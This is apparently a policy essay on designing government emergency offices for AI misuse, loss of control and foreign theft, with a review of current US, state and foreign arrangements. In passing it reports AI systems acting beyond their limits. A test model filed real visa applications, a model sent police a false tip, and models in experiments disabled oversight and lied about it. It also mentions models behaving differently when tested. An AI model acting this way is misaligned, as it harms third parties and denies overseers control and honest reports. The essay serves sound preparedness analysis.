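# One emergency office or several for AI misuse, loss of control and foreign adversaries

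## The three kinds of AI threat and the work of an emergency office

An AI emergency is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system threatens serious harm and a government has little time to act. The worst would be catastrophes, which *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines as harm on the scale of a major natural disaster, with dozens of deaths or more, or billions of dollars in damage. An emergency office would probably spend most of its time handling much smaller events and working out which of them might grow.

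Governments have to decide before an AI emergency who will take the first report, who will judge how serious it is, and who can order a shutdown. Choosing between one office and several for this work is hard mainly because the threats have different causes. People misuse AI, AI systems sometimes act against their operators' intentions, and foreign states use AI as a weapon or steal it.

### Misuse, loss of control and foreign adversaries

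Misuse is harm that a person or group deliberately causes with an AI system that does what they want. For example, a criminal might buy a ready-made AI hacking tool. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) mentions underground marketplaces that sell such tools to people without the skill to build them. Governments worry most about AI systems helping someone with a biological weapon.

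Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly correct or stop it. The press calls this "rogue AI". *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that did little damage. A model that the US developer Anthropic was testing could not load a practice form, found the real one on a State Department website, and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026.

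Not everyone would count that case as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, requires only that human oversight fail to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The phrase already appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds that policymakers still lack a shared meaning they could act on. The looser definition is more useful for an emergency office, because the office may have few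 ways left to respond by the time the strict one applies.

A foreign adversary threat is a hostile state's use of AI against a country, or its theft or sabotage of that country's AI. The usual example is the theft of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. A thief may be able to run the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. In a June 2026 memo, President Trump directed US national security agencies to guard frontier models (the most advanced ones) and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

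| | Misuse | Loss of control | Foreign adversary threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what intends the harm | A person or group | No person; the AI system does something its operators did not ask for | A hostile state |
| Who probably notices first | The victim, the police, or a developer that watches its users' accounts | The developer's staff or monitoring software; sometimes an outsider whom the system has affected | An intelligence agency or the developer's security team |
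| Evidence so far | Real incidents, and AI attack tools on open sale in criminal markets | Laboratory experiments and, in 2026, real incidents during testing | Government warnings and scenario studies, with much of the detail secret |
| What stops it | Safeguards in the model, closed accounts, arrests | Halting the agent, cutting its network access or computing power, withdrawing the model | Cyber defence against attacks; tight security against theft, since little beyond diplomacy helps afterwards |

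The evidence is strongest for misuse. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) places misuse and crime among the risks that already stand out both in actual incidents and in what models can do. For loss of control, the *International AI Safety Report* relied largely on experiments. In one, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The report concluded in February 2026, before the visa filings, that AI systems could not yet operate alone for long enough to escape control permanently. That conclusion is probably out of date, because the report also found that the length of task that AI agents, which take actions by themselves such as running programs or sending messages, could manage had been doubling about every seven months.

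Much of the public analysis of theft by states uses invented scenarios. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) wrote the fullest early set in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, with one scenario for each kind of threat, and asked how the US government would detect and respond to each.

Their theft scenario also shows how hard it is to separate the three classes of threat. A US developer pauses work on a powerful model because its safeguards are not ready. An insider helps a foreign power steal the weights. To overtake the United States, the foreign power uses the model to build stronger ones, and without the missing safeguards it loses control of them. The espionage has then led to a loss of control in another country's data centre, where the original developer cannot shut the models down. If the foreign power does manage to install safeguards, it can instead use the models for cyber and military attacks.

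These threats can also mix without any theft. A state can use a commercial model the way a criminal would, and the early signs are then those of ordinary misuse. A person might also instruct an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or because they believe people should not restrict AI. The *International AI Safety Report* treats this as a possible route to loss of control, though nobody knows how common such motives are. Wasil and colleagues imagine an uncontrolled AI that releases a pathogen and disguises the release as a terrorist attack or a natural outbreak. They call this scenario quite unlikely, but if it happened, hospitals would see the effects before any AI specialist did.

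### The October 2026 federal guidance

The classes sort emergencies by cause, and three US agencies have recently tried to define one of those causes precisely: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes it as the most detailed federal guidance yet on securing the closed environments in which developers test models. The agencies' document calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, which is President Trump's new name for the technology (The American Bazaar, *Trump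 creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy*, 2026).

The central term, "SI control incident", means an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have set those limits to define the task or to keep humans in charge of it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to act. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company notices it, so the threshold is far lower than for loss of control in the strict sense. An agent that breaks a rule but stops at once when told to could still have caused a control incident.

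A footnote distinguishes a control incident from a cybersecurity incident, which US law already defines. The distinction is between events whose source is an AI system and events that target a computer system or information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without anyone's direction. But a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without authority.

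In a prompt injection attack, someone plants hidden instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. NIST, NSA and CISA class the resulting actions as instructed, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. They take the same view of a model in which someone has deliberately built a backdoor. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply in the first hour. An agent that wires money to a stranger may have caused a control incident or may have followed a thief's instructions, and the payment looks the same either way. Someone has to reconstruct what the agent read before classifying the incident.

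The guidance also covers near misses, which are occurrences that caused no control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. An agent that finds an open route out of its test environment and does not take it would presumably qualify. Hoefer explains that collecting near misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, which a single accident does not show.

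Elsewhere the federal government groups a much wider range of AI threats together. A November bulletin, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), puts attacks on AI systems under the same heading as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. At the workshop, held in May, Nelson (2026) noted in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that AI could be the victim of an incident or could serve as a deceiver for either the attacker or the defender. In December CISA issued separate advice on containing intrusions in which the attackers use AI agents, as Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*. Different threats evidently need different instructions, but they don't necessarily need different agencies, since CISA worked on both the October and the December documents.

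### From warning to review

The October guidance divides a company's work into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. A government office needs more stages because it also has to decide who should handle an event.

Researchers inside AI companies are often the first to see a dangerous capability. To get warning before anything goes wrong, Wasil and colleagues want officials to interview these researchers regularly, perhaps monthly, and to staff a hotline with people who can understand what callers report. Sources disagree about how much time a warning gives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* expects loss of control to emerge gradually, but in the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, an AI system that helps to improve itself passes the best human scientists within a few days to a few months. For theft of model weights, warning is nearly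 all an emergency office can provide, because nobody can recall the weights once they are out.

Detection means noticing that an event has begun. For loss of control, this depends heavily on the developers. Somani and colleagues found that developers' own tests and monitoring receive little independent checking. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. Outsiders sometimes notice what the developer has missed, so the October guidance asks companies to open channels for reports from affected third parties. Governments learn of events through incident reporting and information sharing, which are easy to confuse. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority, and information sharing as a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments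 so that all of them can learn.

Triage is the initial judgement of how serious a reported event is, what kind of event it may be, and who should act. The tools for making this judgement are poor. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. The October guidance leaves each organisation to set its own severity scores and lists severity scoring as an area for future work. A duty officer could therefore receive reports from two companies that use incompatible scales.

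Attribution means establishing who or what caused the incident. If an attacker planted an instruction, investigators have to find the attacker, with help from intelligence officers if a foreign service was behind it. If nobody gave an instruction, engineers have to work out why the model did what it did. Attribution may take weeks, and containment, which means stopping the incident from spreading, usually cannot wait that long, so the two run side by side.

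Wasil and colleagues would have the government respond to a runaway research system within 48 hours by halting development, securing the weights and bringing AI experts together with national security experts. Somani and colleagues think that ordinary security tools such as firewalls and malware detection remain essential but may not be enough, and that containment can fail altogether if a system has gained significant control over resources before anyone notices. Gruetzemacher (2026) offers one of the few frameworks for responding after control is lost. It separates containing an AI system from neutralising it, and treats resilience, meaning infrastructure and institutions that can withstand the damage, as a separate task.

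Recovery returns systems to normal use. Agents need an extra step because restarting one can restart the problem. The October guidance asks companies to verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume. In the last stage, review, investigators establish the root cause, record what the responders did, and change the plans. A government that handles few AI emergencies will learn slowly from those alone, so reviewing near misses is more valuable than it may seem.

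### All-hazards planning, command and coordination

Emergency planners have long faced a similar problem with floods, chemical leaks and epidemics. They commonly take an all-hazards approach, preparing one set of general response functions for every emergency and adding supplements for particular hazards. A flood and a chemical leak both call for a staffed phone line, public warnings and a room where officials can meet, but only the leak calls for protective suits. The October guidance similarly builds on NIST's general cybersecurity framework and adds what is new about agents, mainly that they act by themselves and do not behave the same way every time.

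All-hazards planning does not determine how many offices there should be, because the number of plans need not match the number of agencies. Five agencies can work from one plan, for example.

The phrase "one office" also leaves open how much power the office has. An office that commands can order other agencies, or companies, to act, and it answers for the result. A coordinator brings agencies together and decides who does what, while each agency keeps its own staff and legal powers. The "AI Emergency Response Unit" that Wasil and colleagues propose would be a coordinator, despite its name. It would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate with other departments and alert national security advisers. The stated purpose of the federal task force that President Trump created in October 2026 is also coordination. Arguing for a coordinator is very different from arguing for a body that can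 cut the power to a data centre, and people who want "one office for AI" do not always specify which they mean.

Supporters of a single office want one body to handle every AI emergency from warning to review, with one hotline and one set of plans. Supporters of specialised institutions want a separate body for each threat, because catching a criminal, stopping a runaway agent and countering a foreign intelligence service take different staff and powers. A third proposal, between these two, is a shared coordinator that would receive the first report and decide who does what, while lead agencies chosen in advance for each type of incident carry out the response.

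## Who responds to AI emergencies today

No single US agency is in charge of AI emergencies. Several agencies each do part of the work, and since October 2026 a temporary White House task force has tried to coordinate them. Of the three designs, this is closest to the shared coordinator, but the government has not publicly named a lead agency for each type of incident. The FBI and the intelligence agencies already know roughly what their jobs are when criminals or foreign spies are behind an attack, but no agency has traditionally been responsible for loss of control. California, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China have divided the work differently, mostly by adding AI to the work of existing institutions.

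### The June 2026 executive order and memorandum

President Trump set out most of the current federal roles in two documents in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mainly with AI models that are good at hacking. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers how military and intelligence agencies use AI and how they help American AI companies against foreign states.

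| Body | Main tasks under the two documents | Threat that the tasks mostly address |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Forms a clearinghouse that finds and confirms software flaws and coordinates the patches | Cyberattacks, whoever launches them |
| NSA | Decides which models are "covered frontier models"; helps willing companies to secure their models | Foreign adversaries and cyber misuse |
| CISA | Issues binding cyber defence directives to civilian agencies; helps states, rural hospitals and utilities to get defensive tools | Cyberattacks |
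| Commerce, through NIST | Advises on the tests and the voluntary access scheme for covered models | Cyber misuse |
| Energy | Applies AI to national security work; helps to plan secure computing facilities and to protect companies | Foreign adversaries |
| Director of National Intelligence | Directs the collection and analysis of intelligence on foreign AI | Foreign adversaries |
| Attorney General | Gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Misuse |
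| Office of Personnel Management | Starts a reserve of outside AI experts whom agencies can call on | Any |

Most of these tasks are preparation. The clearinghouse, for example, is meant to get flaws patched before anyone exploits them. Once an emergency had begun, CISA would have the clear job of defending civilian networks, and the FBI would have that of leading federal investigations of computer intrusions. The expert reserve would supply extra specialists, though NSPM-11 only told officials to "initiate efforts" to create it within 120 days.

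The order also sets up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. It expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking would apparently not be covered, even if it gave unusually good help with a biological weapon or was hard to control.

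NSPM-11 comes closer to naming an emergency function. It defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, remedying and recovering from failures or data losses in AI systems, whether caused by malfunctions or hostile attacks. But the published text never uses the term again and does not assign the work to anyone. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may have done so. The definition is also narrow. It concerns AI systems that degrade or leak data, so an agent that works properly but harms someone outside the agency does not easily fit.

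Cyber threats dominate both documents for the fairly accidental reason that AI suddenly got better at hacking. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, traces the current set of leading agencies to that progress. Treasury had very little to do with AI policy until Anthropic announced its Mythos model in the spring of 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the heads of the largest banks together that same day, and within about two months the department was leading the clearinghouse. If the next shock came from biology, Horizon expects that the offices with experience of biological incidents would become more prominent. This is a sensible way to react to one threat, but it means the government partly chooses its lead agency after the shock has arrived.

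Staffing is another weak point. CISA lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director by June, according to Horizon. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the executive order's drafting and advises on nearly every part of it, has only a few dozen people. The National Security Council, which used to be central to settling such questions between departments, has no role in the order.

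Practice has already moved away from the two June documents. Neither gives the Commerce Department a leading role, and NSPM-11 does not mention it. Yet *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October Commerce was managing the voluntary model reviews and had used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Commerce houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already had voluntary agreements with the main developers and experience testing models for cyber and biological risks. By autumn, an official who relied on the June documents to decide whom to call about a dangerous new model could easily have called the wrong department.

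### Stopping a model with export controls

Commerce also has the closest thing to a power to shut off an AI model. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, which restrict the foreign sale of technology with military uses. Until June, it had used them for AI mostly to restrict sales of chips and the machines that make them. That month, days after the executive order, the department used the same powers to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

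The result was much broader than a limit on foreign sales. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12 and restored them only on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The analysis concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims one.

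The episode shows that the federal government can get a model off the market quickly, but also that its method is improvised. Neither June document mentions export controls, and they work only in some emergencies because they govern who may receive a technology. They could cut off foreign customers who were misusing a model, but they would do little about an agent already running out of control on its American developer's own computers, and nothing about a copy that a foreign state had already stolen. In June the department that imposed the restriction also had to decide when to lift it, and there was no public standard for either decision.

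### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. Its four leaders all have other jobs. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management. The vice president, the defense secretary, the Treasury secretary and David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, are also members (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

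The group adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on October 15, which began a 120-day term. The term ends in mid-February 2027 unless Trump extends it. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, describes this as a short window for some very difficult questions. At the same meeting, the members asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications (those with both civilian and military uses), and "model control and accountability". Sacks, who co-chairs that council, will lead the study.

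These areas only partly match the three kinds of threat. Model control corresponds to loss of control. The other two areas are defined by the kind of damage, so a cyberattack belongs in the first area whether a criminal, a foreign state or an unsupervised agent carried it out. The theft of model weights does not clearly fit any area, although it may come under cybersecurity.

Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) lists three committees. Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a separate working group on the safety accord that several AI companies signed with Trump in September. The accord is one page long and has no penalties or timetable. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but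 declined to sign.

Michael's committee matters most for emergencies. The White House asked him to review and develop ways for AI companies to give the government early warnings and systematic notifications of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". (A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.) Reuters's description of his task covers how the government would receive warnings but not who would act on them, even though the committee has "response" in its name.

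The Force started demanding reports before it had a protocol for them. Its first action followed the visa applications by Anthropic's test model, as Gold (2026) explains in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The four leaders told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and warned that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrections. A faster protocol would have shortened the delay by days at most in another Anthropic incident, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. By Hoefer's account, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, so most of the delay came before the company knew it had anything to report.

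A day after the Force's first meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published their guidance on control incidents. It set up channels for companies to share information on incidents and near misses with the three agencies. Hoefer sees the two efforts as complementary, because Michael's covers incidents broadly and the agencies' guidance gives more detail on agents that cross a boundary by themselves. That division is plausible in principle, but a company that has just found an agent in someone else's network may not know whether it got there by itself. In October, the company had two places in the federal government to report the same incident.

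The Force itself has no operational power. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force has no statutory authority or budget and answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. So the Force cannot order a company to shut down a model, send investigators to a data centre or fine anyone for reporting late.

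The Force's leaders have more power than the Force itself. Ferguson's agency can demand documents, and was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic when Trump appointed him. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. All four leaders have direct access to the White House, and after June no AI company could assume that a White House request was optional. In an emergency, officials with separate powers would probably use the Force to agree on who will use theirs. Coordinators normally do this, but the Force depends heavily on which officials take part and whether they agree. Curi describes sharp divisions within the administration, with Bessent and Wiles favouring some oversight while Sacks and Michael worry about slowing development.

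In November the Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which has more conventional legal power behind it. The task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and serves as its main link to the White House group (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). It also took over the unit that sues states over their AI laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*). On December 3 the department announced guidance to help prosecutors judge whether companies that develop, deploy or use AI have adequate compliance programmes (US Department of Justice, 2026, *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance*). Prosecutors can punish misuse and perhaps negligence, but they mostly act after an emergency has happened.

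The White House Force urged agencies in November to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website. If that is right, the Force was again relying on other agencies for powers it does not have.

Whatever protocol Michael produces will need a permanent owner after February, and Curi reports no firm plan for one. Kupor suggested that the government might divide AI regulation among several agencies, but said it was too early to know what the Force would recommend. Such a split would move the United States closer to specialised institutions, unless a successor kept the coordinating role.

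### The bills before Congress

Congress could settle part of this by law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI as of December 4, 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

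None of these is law. If one passed, Commerce would have an explicit legal basis for the kind of action it took in June through export controls. But a regulator that can block a release is not yet an emergency service. Evaluators inside a company might help detect an incident as it begins, but others would still have to catch a foreign thief or treat the victims of a pathogen.

### California

California has the clearest single point of contact. Its Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to wildfires, earthquakes and floods. Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may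 be the police or another public safety agency. The public can also report incidents to the office.

The law covers all three kinds of threat through this one channel. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk (for example, a model's help with a biological weapon), a loss of control that causes death or injury, and the theft of model weights that leads to death or injury. It also includes cases where nobody is hurt but a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

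These thresholds are high. If a foreign state stole a model's weights, California's emergency office might not hear about it until the thief had used them to injure someone, when the warning would be nearly useless. Anthropic's visa applications would probably not have qualified either. The office does get some earlier information, because the law requires large developers to send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

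In terms of the three designs, California has a single office for intake and little more. The law gives the office no power to order a shutdown, and the state's attorney general, not the office, can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The office can share reports with other state agencies and the federal government. It can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of its own, so a good federal protocol might spare companies from reporting everything twice.

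### The United Kingdom

The British arrangement looks most like a shared coordinator with specialised leads, because the government handles nearly all emergencies that way. Each major risk has a lead government department that plans for it and runs the response. The Home Office leads on terrorism, for instance, and the health department on epidemics. The Cabinet Office supports the departments and, for the most serious crises, brings ministers and officials together in its briefing rooms, known as COBR.

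Two technical bodies would supply much of the expertise in an AI emergency. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models and studies both misuse and loss of control. It is a research organisation that depends largely on companies' voluntary cooperation, and it has no legal power to withdraw a model. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, is used to dealing with hostile states. It helps victims of serious cyberattacks, while the National Crime Agency pursues the criminals behind them.

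An AI-assisted cyberattack would fit easily into existing arrangements, and the health department would be the obvious lead for an AI-assisted epidemic. It is less clear who would lead the response to a runaway model. The science department has the experts and seems the natural choice, but it has much less practice at running emergencies than the Home Office. If the model was also breaking into networks, the cyber centre would have a strong claim to lead the technical work. The Cabinet Office exists partly to settle such disputes and, unlike the Super Intelligence Force, will still exist next year. In an extreme case, ministers could make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a power that no government used in the Act's first twenty years.

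### The European Union

European law also sends incident reports to more than one authority, but divides them by type of AI product. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as AI in a medical device, must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The deadline is usually 15 days, but 10 for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate.

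The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI adds reporting deadlines for these models. Companies that signed it have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including model weights leaving the company's control. At least for the first report, the deadline and recipient are the same whether a thief took the weights or the model copied itself out.

Unlike the American task force, the Commission can formally request under Article 93 that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that refuse. It may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, so the process could be slow in an emergency. The Act leaves national security to the member states. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model from a European company, the AI Office would receive the company's report, but national governments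 would have to deal with the spies. This division makes the EU closest to the design with separate institutions, although its lawmakers did not base it on types of threat.

### China

China has included AI in an all-hazards emergency plan. The National Emergency Response Plan of 2025, which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued jointly, lists AI security alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

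China also has one plan but several responsible bodies. The party leadership and the State Council are at the top, and ministries and local governments handle emergencies in their own fields. The Cyberspace Administration of China is the central body for cyber incidents and also regulates much of the country's AI. Under rules in force since November 2025, network operators must report serious cyber incidents within hours. The arrangement resembles a shared coordinator with specialised leads, but the coordinator is far stronger than in Britain or the United States because the Chinese leadership can order a ministry or a company to act.

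The listing shows that China's leaders regard AI as a possible source of national emergencies and want officials to prepare for one, but it doesn't show how well prepared those officials are. Whether a provincial official would know how to handle a report of a runaway agent depends on the detailed plans, training and exercises under the general plan.

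## The case for one office for all AI threats

The best argument for a single office comes from research on floods, explosions and earthquakes. In *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* (1994), E. L. Quarantelli, a sociologist at the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center, drew on about four decades of this research to describe good planning. He noticed that many places planned separately for floods, chemical leaks and nuclear accidents, usually with a different organisation for each, and he thought this was a mistake.

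### Demands from the hazard and demands from the response

Quarantelli's argument depends on a distinction between two sources of work in a disaster. Some comes from the hazard itself. A flood requires sandbags, and a radiation leak requires medical examinations. He calls this work "agent generated", where "agent" means the cause of the disaster, not an AI agent. The rest comes from the response. Once many organisations arrive, someone has to mobilise staff, divide up the tasks, pass on information, make decisions and keep the groups out of each other's way.

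Dealing with the hazard itself takes different work in different disasters, but managing the response raises similar problems whatever the cause, because the responders create them. Managing the response can also be the harder part. Canadian researchers counted 346 organisations at the site of a huge fire near Nanticoke in 1990, and Quarantelli's centre once found 68 fire departments at a single disaster. Key officials tend to work until they are exhausted, and their replacements then lack information they need, partly because nobody wrote it down.

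Quarantelli favoured an all-hazards approach and thought there should be "only one major organization responsible for coordinating the overall planning". He expected this to cost less and leave fewer gaps and overlaps. He also saw a political advantage, because people who worry about different hazards can lobby together for one well-funded programme.

He thought the important differences between disasters were how much warning people get, how fast the event develops, how far it spreads and whether anyone can control it. Disasters with different labels can be alike in these ways. Most earthquakes and most explosions, for example, come without warning, although earthquakes are natural and explosions usually aren't. *Different Types Of Disasters And Planning Implications* (1991), from the same research centre, also questions the usual distinction between natural and human-caused disasters.

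If he was right, sorting AI emergencies by cause may be a poor way to plan for them. A foreign spy stealing a model's weights and a model copying itself to an outside server are different classes of threat, but both leave a copy running somewhere the developer cannot reach, and the government has to work out what it can do. Planners who sorted emergencies by how reversible they are would group these two together.

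### The same distinction for AI

Suppose a government gets three calls in one week. The first is from a developer that has found someone copied its model weights to a foreign server. The second is about an AI agent that has entered a hospital's network without being instructed to. The third is from a company that thinks one of its users got real help with making a pathogen.

The three threats require different responses. Counterintelligence officers have to find a foreign thief, engineers have to halt a runaway agent and look for copies of it, and police and health officials have to find a user who has misused AI and whatever that user has made. But in all three cases, an official has to understand the caller's report and judge how serious it is, reach the developer's engineers at night, get outside experts permission to see secret evidence, keep a log that the next shift can use, and brief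 the president. Three separate offices would each have to build the ability to do all of this.

Wasil and colleagues describe one such failure, in which a junior official gets a worrying report about a model and either does not know whom to tell or tells someone senior who lacks the background to see the danger and dismisses it. This could easily happen with a model that is unusually good at AI research, since that skill does not look like a weapon. A better hotline at the FBI would not help with a report that went to the Energy Department.

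A single office would also take on work that no existing organisation is responsible for. Quarantelli found that disasters create tasks outside any organisation's normal duties, such as searching for large numbers of missing people, and that officials sometimes make poor decisions about these tasks or none at all. Responding to a loss of control is mostly a task of this kind. If there were three specialised offices, each could leave an incident of uncertain cause to the others, whereas a single office would have to handle it.

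The analogy with floods has limits. Quarantelli's evidence came from natural disasters and technological accidents, but a foreign intelligence service, unlike a flood, watches the response. Telling the public quickly may be right when an AI agent is loose in hospital networks and wrong when investigators are still following a spy, so informing the public is less of a shared task across AI threats than across natural disasters. Quarantelli also set catastrophes aside as different in kind from ordinary disasters, and AI catastrophes are what many supporters of a single office worry about most. Triage, staffing and record-keeping seem to carry over better to AI.

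A single AI office, like any other, could also plan well and still respond badly. Quarantelli (1993) found only a partial correlation between planning for disasters and managing them well. His paper, *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, draws partly on more than 535 field studies by his centre. He listed planning for a specific hazard among the reasons plans turn out badly, but he also blamed officials who expected a plan to run itself.

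### Scarce experts

Quarantelli found that most disasters attract more than enough people and equipment, and that the difficulty is using them well. AI emergencies will probably have a shortage of both, which strengthens the argument for a single office.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* examines how the US government could bring in outside specialists during a crisis. It says the teams at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the national laboratories are capable but typically small and overextended. Most relevant experts work for AI companies, universities and non-profit groups. Hiring hundreds of them permanently at competitive salaries would cost the government too much, and federal pay limits would probably prevent it.

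Borrowing them is slow. The Institute picks out three legal routes as the most promising, and all three have serious drawbacks:

- Assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act let the government share the cost with a person's employer, but they exclude profit-making companies, where much of the expertise is.
- Appointments as an expert or consultant are open to people from those companies, but the appointees may not do work that regular employees already do.
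- Schedule A appointments, an exception to normal hiring rules, allow a wider range of work but no sharing of costs, so a well-paid engineer might have to accept a large pay cut.

Even these faster routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months more, and access to the most sensitive intelligence can take over a year. Many AI experts in the United States are not citizens and cannot get a clearance. Others own shares in AI companies and would have to sell them, or otherwise resolve the conflict of interest, for a job that might last a few weeks.

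Separate offices would make the shortage of AI experts worse. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns that agencies could compete for the same few people during a crisis because they don't share information in real time. Their hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to recruit and assess specialists quickly. One office could keep a single list of cleared experts and employ a few recruiters who knew the field. The experts' skills are also fairly transferable between threats. The Institute sorts AI security talent into eight groups, including model evaluation, adversarial defence, and data integrity and forensics. Someone who can reconstruct what an AI agent read and did would be useful whether a criminal, a spy or the model itself caused the incident.

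But the Institute does not recommend a single emergency office. Its most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps of cleared experts who train together and can be called up by the government in a crisis. It suggests four possible homes for the corps: the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NIST. Such a reserve, which NSPM-11 directs officials to start building, could serve one office or several. So the shortage of experts is a strong argument for hiring and clearing them centrally, but a weaker one for having one office manage every emergency.

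### One place to report and one person to answer for the result

A company that discovers an AI incident should not have to choose between two federal channels, as American developers did in October 2026. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a single hub, probably run by NIST, where companies, researchers and the public could report incidents in confidence. This would save time and let the same analysts see all the reports. If one model helped a criminal in March and escaped its test environment in April, separate offices might each treat the incident they saw as isolated.

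A single place to report does not require a single office to respond, as California's arrangement shows. Supporters of a single office therefore also have to argue that one person should be responsible for what happens after a report is made.

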